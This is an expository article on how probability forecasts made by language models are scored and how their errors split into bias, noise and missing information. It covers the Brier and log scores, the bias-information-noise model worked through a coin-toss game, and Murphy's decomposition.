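# Bias, noise and missing information in language model forecasts

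## Probability forecasts by language models and how they are scored

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known. People have long made such forecasts about events such as rain and elections, and in the past few years researchers have begun to get them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models are usually asked binary questions, which are later resolved as yes or no. The best systems are now close to skilled human forecasters. In July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from them on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professionals did better than a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

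An accuracy score shows how far forecasts were from the outcomes, but not why. Forecasting research distinguishes three sources of error. Bias is a tilt toward "yes" or "no" across many questions, noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and missing information is evidence about the outcome that the forecaster did not find or use. The distinction matters in practice because averaging ten answers from the same model can remove some of the noise, but not a bias that all ten share.

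### One wrong forecast, and many

In January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. The forecasting platform Metaculus then ran a tournament question on whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1, 2025. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran an agent, a language model that can search the web and use other tools before it answers, on this question five times. The five probabilities averaged 0.57, and the question resolved "no".

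The agent's average forecast of 0.57 could have been too high for several reasons. The agent may lean toward "yes" on questions of every kind, and without that bias its forecast might have been 0.40. The five runs also varied widely (their standard deviation was 0.20), so another five might have had a different average. In one run, which ended at 0.28, the agent took account of a fact it missed in the other four, that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand. The forecast may also have been sound, since an event with a true chance of 57% fails to happen 43 times in 100. Murphy's record of the runs makes missing information look like the best explanation, but it cannot rule out that the run that ended at 0.28 was closer by luck. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) call separating noise from bias on a single event "difficult, arguably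 impossible".

With many questions, it becomes possible to separate bias, noise and missing information. Suppose an agent answers 200 questions, of which 60 turn out "yes", and its probabilities average 0.40. The events happened 30% of the time, so its forecasts tilt ten points toward "yes". If it gave higher probabilities on average to the 60 events that happened than to the 140 that did not, its forecasts carry information. Variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes is noise. With 200 questions, luck alone typically moves the share of "yes" outcomes by about three points, so a ten-point tilt is unlikely to be due to luck. With only 20 questions, luck moves the share by about ten points, and the same tilt could easily be an accident.

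### The scores

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The WorldAtlas forecast scores (0.57 − 0)² = 0.325, and the run that ended at 0.28 scores 0.078. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Some recent work, including Murphy's, converts the average into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 0.5 scores 50.

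The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The average WorldAtlas forecast gave "no" a probability of 0.43, for a log score of −0.84; the sceptical run gave it 0.72, for a score of −0.33. Scores closer to zero are better. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalise confident mistakes. If an event does not happen, moving the forecast from 0.90 to 0.99 worsens the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the log penalty, from −2.30 to −4.61. A forecast of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so researchers usually cap the probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) keep probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst possible log score to about −6.9.

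Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. A little algebra shows why for the Brier score. If the event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the term (*p* − *q*)² in the expected score depends on the reported probability *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals the forecaster's belief *q*. If *q* is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0, where lower is better. Scoring by absolute distance from the outcome does not reward honest reports in this way, because a forecaster who believed 0.7 would have a lower expected distance by reporting 1.0 (0.30) than by reporting 0.7 (0.42).

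An average score combines different qualities of a set of forecasts, which three terms help to distinguish. The base rate is the share of questions in a set that resolve "yes". Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Turtel and colleagues tested models on 965 questions with a base rate of 28.5%. Someone who answered 0.285 to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all, and would have an average Brier score of 0.204.

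Before any forecasting training, the language model GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.186 on the same questions. To measure its calibration, Turtel and colleagues sorted its forecasts into ten bins by probability, took the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of "yes" outcomes, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. The resulting expected calibration error was 0.110, far worse than the constant answer's error of zero. They measured discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the model reached 0.725. The model beat the constant answer on the Brier score because it could tell likely events from unlikely ones, even though its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

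### How a language model arrives at a probability

A forecast starts from a question with exact resolution criteria and a cutoff date, and the model may not use evidence from after that date. In one question dated December 3, 2025, for example, Turtel and colleagues ask whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. Under the question's criteria, informal understandings and one-sided pauses do not count.

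Waiting for events is slow, so most experiments use questions that have already resolved. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, gives an agent such a question, a simulated forecast date, and only the evidence available before that date. Knowledge of the outcome can still reach the model through its training data or a search, a problem called leakage. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how an innocent query such as "Google stock price analysis" can return a later article that states whether the share price reached the level in question. Murphy restricts searches by date, has a second model discard pages with later content, cuts data series off at the forecast date and blocks web addresses that might reveal the answer. An audit still flagged 1.5% of the search results that got through, and these affected 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent had searched the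 web.

The next step is to supply the model with evidence or have it search for some. In simpler designs, a researcher fixes the procedure in advance. Turtel and colleagues, for example, put summaries of news articles in the prompt, using ten for the ceasefire question. In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, choosing each one based on the previous results.

The model then reasons in writing, and in Murphy's system it also records a probability at every step. In the sceptical WorldAtlas run, the probability started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after a first search suggested that attempts at renaming usually fail. It rose to 0.65 after the model found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there for seven steps, then fell to 0.28 in the final answer. No new search result caused that last drop. The model had already found signs that the maps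 were static, but it put them together only in its closing reasoning. Missing information therefore has to include evidence that a forecaster has but fails to use.

More research often improves a forecast, but it can also make the model more confident without making it more accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two trained agents over 229 questions. One agent's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 as it worked. The other's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

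The model writes its final probability as text, without calculating it from a formula, and a program extracts the number. Murphy also tested a formula. He had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", then combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the probabilities the model wrote directly.

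Because a model's output involves random sampling, the same prompt can lead to different searches, reasoning and probabilities. Each attempt is called a rollout. Alur and colleagues attribute the instability of single rollouts to missed evidence, fixation on a wrong base rate and occasional random outliers. Developers therefore run several rollouts (five in Murphy's main experiments, ten in *AIA Forecaster*) and aggregate them, most simply by taking the mean or median. The Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average score of the rollouts, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. The five WorldAtlas runs had an average Brier score of about 0.36, and their mean forecast scored 0.325, though the best single run scored much better. *AIA Forecaster* also uses a supervisor, another model that looks for disagreements among the rollouts and runs new searches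 to resolve them.

A last step, recalibration, adjusts the resulting probability with a fixed formula, usually Platt scaling. Platt scaling converts the probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts back. Developers normally fit the constants on past questions. Alur and colleagues, who found that language models' forecasts stay too close to 0.5, instead took a multiplier of √3 from earlier work and set the added constant to zero. This turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.90 into 0.98. With these constants, the formula moves every forecast away from 0.5, including those on the wrong side of it, so it would make the WorldAtlas forecast worse by raising it from 0.57 to 0.62.

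Some forecasting models have been trained further with reinforcement learning on questions that have already resolved. The model answers using evidence dated before the outcome, and its reward is a proper score of the probability it states. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues use the negative Brier score. They sample eight rollouts per question, then make reasoning that scored above the group's average more likely and reasoning that scored below it less likely.

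### Error that no one could have avoided

The formula for the expected Brier score also separates avoidable from unavoidable error if *q* is instead defined as the probability that all the evidence available on the forecast date would justify. The avoidable error is then (*p* − *q*)², while *q*(1 − *q*) remains however good the forecaster is. Statisticians call the uncertainty behind this remainder aleatory. Satopää and colleagues attribute it to signals that are not yet available when the forecaster has to answer. Missing information, measured against perfect foresight, therefore has an avoidable part and an unavoidable one. For example, any agent could have found the static maps on WorldAtlas in the spring of 2025, but no search could have established whether an editor would redraw them in June.

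The unavoidable part of the Brier score varies greatly between questions. Whether a share price will be higher in a month is close to a coin toss, so the lowest expected score is near 0.25, and every method that Murphy compared scored at chance on such questions. Whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month is nearly certain, so the lowest expected score is near zero. Across twelve configurations and 400 questions, he found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between methods for under 3%. A raw Brier score may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the forecaster's skill, and two systems can be compared only on the same questions. A question's difficulty, measured this way, is not quite the same as its unavoidable error, because a question would also count as hard if all twelve configurations overlooked the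 same evidence.

Nobody can observe *q* directly, so the usual substitute is the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) even trains models toward the price instead of the outcome, on the assumption that the price approximates the true chance given the information available online. Results from Alur and colleagues suggest that this assumption is only roughly right. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and their system 0.126, yet a weighted mix of the two reached 0.106. If the price had already reflected everything knowable, mixing in a weaker forecaster should not have helped. Some of the market's error was therefore avoidable, and a study that uses the price as *q* will wrongly attribute that part to chance.

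## The bias, information and noise model

Satopää and colleagues introduce the bias, information and noise (BIN) model with a coin game because its true probabilities can be calculated, unlike the probability of a ceasefire. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability that both tosses come up heads. The four possible sequences are equally likely, so the base rate is 0.25. A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular round should answer 0.25, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875 over many rounds.

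### Three forecasters who know the first toss

Suppose the researcher reveals the first toss before the forecaster answers. If it is tails, two heads are impossible and the right forecast is 0. If it is heads, the right forecast is 0.5. The forecasts now vary between rounds but still average 0.25, and they are correlated with the outcome, because the forecast was 0.5 in every round that ended in two heads. The Brier score is 0 after tails and 0.25 after heads, which averages 0.125. This forecaster has no bias or noise, so all of the remaining error comes from not knowing the second toss.

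A biased forecaster also sees the first toss but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time. He answers 0 after tails and 0.6 after heads. His answers average 0.30, five points above the base rate, and his Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.13. If he saw no toss, he would answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 every time, which is even further above the base rate.

A misled forecaster sees the first toss and the toss of an unrelated coin, which she mistakes for the second toss of the game. She answers 1 if both were heads and 0 otherwise. Her answers average 0.25, so she has no bias. But she is wrong in a quarter of rounds, so her Brier score is 0.25. She would have done better to ignore both tosses and answer 0.25 every time.

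The misled forecaster's extra error counts as noise in the model, even though she would give the same answer every time she saw the same two tosses. Asking her ten times and averaging her answers would therefore change nothing. Averaging over many forecasters would help if each of them mistook a different unrelated coin for the second toss. After a first toss of heads, about half of them would answer 1 and half 0, so their mean would be close to 0.5. Overall, the mean forecast would score about 0.125, as good as the forecaster who was not misled.

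### The covariance identity

A short piece of algebra splits the Brier score into the three kinds of error. Write *F* for the forecast and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The average of (*F* − *Y*)² equals the squared difference between the two means plus the variance of *F* − *Y*. That variance is Var(*F*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*F*, *Y*), where the covariance measures how far forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. Attaching one covariance to each variance gives

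expected Brier score = (mean *F* − mean *Y*)² + [Var(*F*) − Cov(*F*, *Y*)] + [Var(*Y*) − Cov(*F*, *Y*)].

This regroups the covariance decomposition introduced in *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982). The squared difference between the means measures bias. The last bracket measures missing information. With perfect foresight, the forecasts would equal the outcomes, so the covariance would equal Var(*Y*) and the bracket would be zero.

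The middle bracket measures noise. It includes the covariance because the variance of a calibrated forecast equals its covariance with the outcome, as Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Partial Information Framework*. In the coin game, for example, half the rounds where a calibrated forecaster says 0.5 end in two heads, so multiplying each forecast by the outcome gives the same average as multiplying it by itself. Calibrated forecasters therefore have a noise term of zero, however much their forecasts vary. The variance of their forecasts measures information. In the coin game, it is 0 for someone who always answers 0.25, 0.0625 for someone who knows one toss, and 0.1875 for someone who knows both, which is the variance of the outcome and the highest value possible.

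The identity reproduces the scores of all three forecasters who know the first toss:

| Forecaster | Squared bias | Noise | Missing information | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the coin is fair | 0 | 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 0 | 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Believes heads has probability 0.6 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 | 0.1875 − 0.075 = 0.1125 | 0.13 |
| Takes an unrelated toss for the second | 0 | 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.25 |

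The biased forecaster's only fault is a wrong belief about the coin, and no irrelevant toss influenced him, yet his noise term is 0.015, six times his squared bias. He also seems to be missing less information than the forecaster who knows that the coin is fair (0.1125 against 0.125), although both saw the same toss. Both results arise because his mistake changes a forecast of 0.5 into 0.6 but leaves a forecast of 0 unchanged, which multiplies the gap between his two possible forecasts by 1.2. The covariance of his forecasts with the outcome also grows by a factor of 1.2, but their variance grows by 1.44, and the model counts the amount by which the variance exceeds the covariance as noise.

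The noise term can even be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of variation. A timid forecaster who knows the first toss but answers 0.15 or 0.35, instead of 0 or 0.5, has no bias on average, and her noise term is 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015.

A further problem is that probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so a large bias forces the noise to be small, whatever the forecaster is like. Forecasts that average 0.5 can have a variance of up to 0.25, if half of them are 0 and half are 1, but forecasts that average 0.95 cannot have a variance above 0.0475. Satopää and colleagues give this constraint as their reason for estimating the components on a scale without limits.

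### The model on an unbounded scale

The bias, information and noise model uses the probit scale, which is based on a function, Φ, that turns any number into a probability. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *x*. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84, Φ(2) is 0.98 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. The inverse of Φ turns a probability into its probit, which can be any number from minus to plus infinity.

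The model starts from an imagined universe of past and future signals, each pushing towards or against the event. Their sum is *Z*∗, and the event happens if *Z*∗ is greater than 0. Nobody observes *Z*∗ directly. Across a set of questions, *Z*∗ follows a bell curve with mean μ∗ and a variance fixed at 1, so the base rate is Φ(μ∗). If a quarter of the events happen, μ∗ is −0.67.

A forecaster picks up some of these signals, together with others that have nothing to do with the event, and adds them up into a personal reading of the situation, *Z*. The model describes the reading with three parameters:

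mean of *Z* = μ∗ + μ,  Cov(*Z*, *Z*∗) = γ,  Var(*Z*) = γ + δ.

The bias μ is the difference between the average reading and the average truth, and it can be positive or negative. According to BINtools, the software package for fitting the model, forecasters with a bias of μ believe that the base rate is Φ(μ∗ + μ). If a quarter of events happen, forecasters with a bias of 0.1 believe that 28% do, and forecasters with a bias of 0.5 believe that 43% do.

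The information γ is the covariance between the reading and the truth, and it runs from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, the reading is unrelated to the event. When γ is 1, a forecaster without bias or noise has *Z* = *Z*∗ and knows the outcome. Missing information is 1 − γ.

The noise δ is the variance of the reading minus its covariance with the truth, as in the middle bracket of the identity. Its minimum is 0 and it has no upper limit. A value of 1 means that the forecaster uses as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant ones in the whole universe, which the package's guide calls very high. The model does not distinguish between sources of noise, so a lapse of memory, a misleading article and a clumsy translation of "quite likely" into a number all count, as long as their effect is uncorrelated with the outcome.

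On this scale, the components no longer interfere with one another. More bias shifts the mean of the readings without changing their spread or their covariance with the truth. More noise increases their spread without changing their mean or their covariance with the truth.

The forecaster then has to turn the reading into a probability. Suppose she believes that her reading has no bias and no noise. Her best guess of *Z*∗ is then *Z* itself, and her remaining uncertainty comes only from signals she has not seen, which have a variance of 1 − γ. The probability that *Z*∗ is above 0 is therefore

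*p* = Φ(*Z* / √(1 − γ)).

A better-informed forecaster divides by a smaller number, so the same reading gives a probability closer to 0 or 1. A reading of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.73 if γ is 0.36, and 0.84 if γ is 0.75.

A calibration plot compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened. In simulations in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), bias moves the points on this plot up or down, and noise rotates them. The rotation is usually towards overconfidence, because noise makes forecasts more extreme than the evidence justifies. For example, if a forecaster has no bias, γ and δ are both 0.36, and the base rate is one half, the events she gives a 90% chance happen about 71% of the time. In the model, this overconfidence counts as noise, although in everyday speech and much of psychology it would be called a bias.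 Noise can also rotate the points towards underconfidence, if the irrelevant signals tend to point in the opposite direction from the relevant ones.

Noise also pulls the average forecast towards 0.5, which distorts measurements of bias that compare that average with the base rate. In the model, the average forecast is Φ((μ∗ + μ) / √(1 + δ)). If a quarter of events happen, forecasters with no bias but a noise of 1 will average 32%, so the comparison would show a seven-point tilt towards "yes" even though μ is zero. In the rough test in the opening section, an agent's forecasts averaged 0.40 and 30% of the events happened, and some of that ten-point tilt could come from noise. The problem disappears when the base rate is one half.

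### Why forecasters must not know their own faults

The formula for *p* depends on the assumption that the forecaster believes μ and δ are both zero. Without that assumption, no amount of data could separate the three components. A perfectly rational forecaster who knew her own bias would subtract it, and if she knew how noisy her readings were, she would shrink them towards the base rate by the right amount. Her forecasts would then be indistinguishable from those of someone with no bias or noise but less information, γ²/(γ + δ) instead of γ.

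For example, a forecaster with γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.4 who corrects perfectly for her noise gives the same pattern of forecasts as a noise-free forecaster with γ = 0.2. Someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot tell the two apart.

Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to proper scoring rules. A forecaster who wants a good Brier score has an incentive to remove the faults she knows about, so any bias and noise left in her forecasts should be unknown to her. That is plausible for people who understand how they will be scored. The model's estimates therefore describe the bias and noise in the final answer, after any correction the forecaster has made. If she has successfully corrected for noise, the accuracy she still loses because of it is counted as missing information.

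### Estimating the components

Three features of a data set are enough to estimate the three components roughly by hand. The first step is to convert each forecast into its probit, which in the model equals *Z* / √(1 − γ). Suppose that half of the events happen, so μ∗ is 0, and that the probits have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that they average 0.72 higher for the events that happened than for those that did not. With this base rate, that gap implies that γ is 0.36. The variance of the probits is (γ + δ)/(1 − γ), so δ must be 0.28. Their mean is μ/√(1 − γ), so μ must be 0.20.

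A hand calculation does not show how uncertain its answers are, or account for the similarity between forecasts made by forecasters who read the same news. Satopää and colleagues therefore fit a full statistical model to a control group and a treatment group together, such as people without and with training in probability. The model has ten parameters: the base rate; bias, information and noise for each group; and three covariances for how closely forecasts agree within the control group, within the treatment group and between the two groups. Agreement can come from shared information or shared mistakes, and the covariances do not distinguish between these causes.

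The model treats the forecasters in a group as interchangeable, meaning that their readings differ but they have the same expected bias, information and noise. It also assumes the questions are independent and share a base rate. The results are therefore averages for a group over a set of questions and do not describe any one forecaster or question.

"Yes" also needs to mean the same kind of outcome in every question. If it means that a government falls in one question and survives in the next, a single number for bias has little meaning. Satopää and colleagues reworded the outcomes in their tournament data so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. An upward bias in that data is therefore a tendency to expect too much change.

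Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite probits, so the 2021 paper replaces them with 0.0001 and 0.9999, and the 2022 paper with 0.01 and 0.99. The probit of 0.0001 is −3.7 and that of 0.01 is −2.3, so forecasters who often answer 0 can look considerably noisier under the 2021 rule.

The fitting is Bayesian and starts with a flat prior, under which all combinations of the ten parameters are equally plausible, then updates it on the forecasts and outcomes. No formula exists for the result, so a computer samples from it with a method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It takes 4,000 steps, discards the first 2,000 as a warm-up, and keeps the remaining 2,000 combinations of parameter values, in which more plausible values appear more often. Each parameter's estimate is its average over these combinations, and the middle 95% of its values form a credible interval. If δ is lower for the treatment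 group in 98% of the combinations, the probability that the treatment group has less noise is 0.98. The model fits the two groups jointly because this comparison needs values for both in every combination.

Turtel and colleagues use the same procedure for language models, with the untrained model as the control group and a trained version as the treatment group. They sample five answers to each of their 965 questions, which gives 4,825 forecasts per model.

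### Sharing out an improvement

Estimates of μ, γ and δ show how two groups differ, but not how much each difference affects accuracy. Satopää and colleagues derive an exact formula for the expected Brier score in terms of the base rate and the three components, so we can change one component at a time and recalculate the score. But the effect of each component depends on the other two. With a base rate of one half and no bias, a forecaster with γ = 0.5 has an expected score of 0.167 without noise and 0.270 with a noise of 1, which is worse than if she had always answered 0.5. The same noise raises the score of a forecaster with no information by less, from 0.250 to 0.333.

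Satopää and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Half of the events happen. The control group has no bias and no information, and its noise is infinite, so its forecasts jump at random between 0 and 1. They are right half of the time, for a Brier score of 0.5. The treatment group has perfect information and no noise, and scores 0. The treatment has therefore improved the score by 0.5, and the question is how much of this to attribute to information and how much to noise. The answer depends on which of the two changes first:

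| Order of the changes | Brier score at each stage | Gain from information | Gain from noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, then noise | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noise, then information | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If information changes first, the score stays the same, because infinite noise makes even perfect information useless. Removing the noise then produces the whole gain. If noise changes first, the forecasters still have no information and always answer 0.5, which scores 0.25. Adding information then produces the remaining 0.25 of the gain.

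There is no reason to prefer either order, so the authors average each component's share of the improvement over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. When bias, information and noise all change, there are six orders instead of two. Unlike the separate effects of changing one component at a time, the shares always add up to the total improvement.

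In the example, a score improvement of 3/8 is attributed to noise reduction and 1/8 to information. These figures describe an improvement that has already happened, and they are a poor guide to what would happen if only one component changed. Removing the noise alone would have improved the score by 1/4, and supplying perfect information alone would not have improved it at all.

The same method can divide a group's entire error by comparing the group with an imaginary one that has no bias, no noise and full information. The guide to BINtools does this for simulated forecasters with a strong downward bias (−0.5), little information (0.1) and little noise (0.1). About a fifth of their questions resolve "yes", and their Brier score is 0.172. Missing information accounts for 57% of that score, bias for 27% and noise for 15%.

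The guide also compares these forecasters with a treatment group that has less bias (0.2, upwards instead of downwards), more information (0.3) and more noise (0.3). The treatment group's score is worse, at 0.179. The extra information improves the score by 0.016 and the extra noise worsens it by 0.013. The change in bias also worsens it, by 0.009, even though the bias is less than half as large. This is because noise pulls the average forecast up towards 0.5 when most answers are "no". A downward bias partly cancels that pull, while an upward bias adds to it. Noise also worsens the score more near 0.5, where a given change in the reading moves the probability further than it would near 0. Bias and noise are separate on the probit scale, but their effects on the Brier score interact, so a μ closer to 0 does not guarantee a better score.

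The shares add up to the improvement implied by the fitted model, which differs slightly from the improvement in the actual scores. In the results of Turtel and colleagues, the gap is roughly one to two percent of the untrained model's Brier score. This is small compared with a large training effect, but a component that contributes only a percent or two is no larger than the gap itself.

### Tests of the model

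Satopää and colleagues tested whether the method could recover known values of bias, information and noise from simulated forecasts. They simulated a control group of 75 forecasters (bias 0.50, information 0.20, noise 1.00) and a treatment group of the same size (bias 0.25, information 0.15, noise 0.50), with a base rate of 21%. As they increased the number of questions from 10 to 200 in steps of ten, the credible intervals narrowed toward the true values. The comparisons in their tournament data use between 87 and 191 questions, which by this test is enough for reasonable estimates.

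They also generated 1,000 data sets of 100 questions each, varying the treatment group's components. The root mean square error of the estimates was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05. An error of 0.05 matters little if two groups differ in noise by 0.5, but it would make a difference of 0.05 hard to interpret.

These simulations used data that met all of the model's assumptions. In others, Satopää and colleagues broke the assumptions by making the outcomes of different questions depend on one another or by drawing the readings from a distribution with more extreme values than the bell curve. The method still recovered the true values with reasonable accuracy. In the tournament data, the forecasts for different questions were weakly correlated, at 0.12 on average, and 97% of the correlations were within the range where the method had worked in the simulations.

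In the worked example in the BINtools guide, with 300 questions and 100 forecasters in each group, the estimates of the three components were also encouraging. The information estimates matched the true values of 0.10 and 0.30 to two decimal places, and the noise estimates were 0.12 and 0.31 for true values of 0.10 and 0.30. The estimates of the covariances within the groups were less accurate. In the treatment group the estimate was 0.15, with a credible interval from 0.13 to 0.17 that excluded the true value of 0.20. The control group's estimate was also too low (0.03 instead of 0.05). This is a single simulated data set, and the covariances are secondary when the aim is to compare two groups. They would matter more in a study of how far a group's forecasters share the same errors.

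Accurate parameter recovery does not show that a model describes real forecasts well. To test how well theirs does, Satopää and colleagues fitted simpler versions of it to the tournament data and compared how well each version predicted forecasts not used in the fitting. Leaving out either bias or noise made the predictions worse, but allowing forecasters in the same group to hold different information made little difference.

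They also ran a pilot experiment in which they controlled the sources of error. Human participants watched bots play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The bots followed strategies that ranged from competitive to cooperative, and the participants forecast how play would go.

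A control group saw a limited number of rounds, with few distortions. A second group saw roughly twice as many rounds, which gave it more information. For a third group, the researchers added noise by randomly changing three of the displayed moves, from defection to cooperation or the reverse. A fourth group saw some acts of cooperation shown as defections but no errors in the other direction, which should bias its forecasts. When Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the forecasts, the estimated probabilities reflected each manipulation. This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people produced the forecasts and their readings did not have to follow a bell curve. But the researchers introduced the faults one at a time, and forecasters outside the laboratory usually have several at once.

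## Other ways to split the score, and the model's limits

The bias, information and noise (BIN) model is a recent way of splitting a forecasting score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who tested the WorldAtlas agent) published a much older one in 1973. Machine-learning researchers use a third, which separates the errors that a model repeats from those that change between runs. The three methods can give different diagnoses of the same forecasts.

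### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy's split groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group with how often its events happened. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use it to analyse how AI agents compare with prediction markets. The formula is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its share of "yes" outcomes, averaged over all forecasts. Despite the name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's share of "yes" outcomes and the base rate, also averaged over all forecasts. It measures discrimination, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate × (1 − the base rate), and it depends only on the questions.

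Suppose a language model answers 100 questions. It gives a probability of 0.8 to 50 of them, of which 30 (60%) turn out "yes", and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 10 (20%) do. The base rate is 0.4, and the terms are

reliability = ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02,

resolution = ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04,

uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. All of the reliability error comes from the forecasts of 0.8. Changing them to 0.6 would lower the score to 0.20. Further recalibration could not improve it, because the two groups would still contain the same events. A better score would require forecasts that better separate the events that happen from those that don't.

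*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies Murphy's split to forecasts by Claude Opus, describes uncertainty as irreducible. Better forecasts can't change the uncertainty term, but the total error can still fall to zero, because resolution equals uncertainty when foresight is perfect. The term is therefore different from the unavoidable error in the opening section, which depends on how much anyone could have known on the forecast date.

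The covariance identity splits the same 0.22 differently. The forecasts average 0.5, their variance is 0.09, and their covariance with the outcomes is 0.06. Squared bias is therefore 0.01, noise is 0.03 and missing information is 0.18. These figures show that the forecasts tilt towards "yes" and vary too much, but they do not show that the forecasts of 0.2 were fine. The 0.18 also understates the missing information. When the forecasts of 0.8 are changed to 0.6, bias and noise fall to zero but missing information rises to 0.20, although the language model has lost no evidence.

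Murphy's split cannot distinguish a tilt from overconfidence. The three sets of forecasts below cover the same two groups of 50 questions. They all have a reliability of 0.02, a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.22, to two decimal places.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Squared bias | Noise | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.74 and 0.34 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |
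| 0.74 and 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The forecasts of 0.74 and 0.34 are both 14 points too high, which is a pure tilt. The forecasts of 0.74 and 0.06 are overconfident, meaning too extreme in both directions, but their average equals the base rate. Murphy's split counts both faults as miscalibration, while the covariance identity counts the tilt as bias and the overconfidence as noise.

Murphy's split also has no separate term for noise. In the coin game, the forecaster who took an unrelated toss for the second one scored 0.25, compared with 0.125 for someone who saw only the first toss. Two thirds of that difference (0.083) appears as worse reliability and one third (0.042) as lower resolution. She had the same evidence as the better forecaster, plus an irrelevant toss, but someone who looked only at her low resolution might conclude that she lacked evidence.

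The formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If a single bin held all 100 forecasts in the example, resolution would be zero, reliability would be 0.01, and the terms would add up to 0.25 instead of 0.22. Very small bins make luck look like miscalibration. In a bin of ten questions that each have a true chance of 50%, luck alone produces an average squared gap of 0.025, more than the reliability term in the example.

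Even so, the split is useful for comparing forecasters on the same questions, because the uncertainty term cancels out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that an agent's lead over the market price equals its advantage in resolution plus its advantage in reliability. They calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares five ways of making agents forecast together, on only 100 questions. As predicted, agents that aligned on a consensus had very low resolution and very low reliability error relative to the point they converged on. Such forecasts can look well calibrated while barely distinguishing one event from another.

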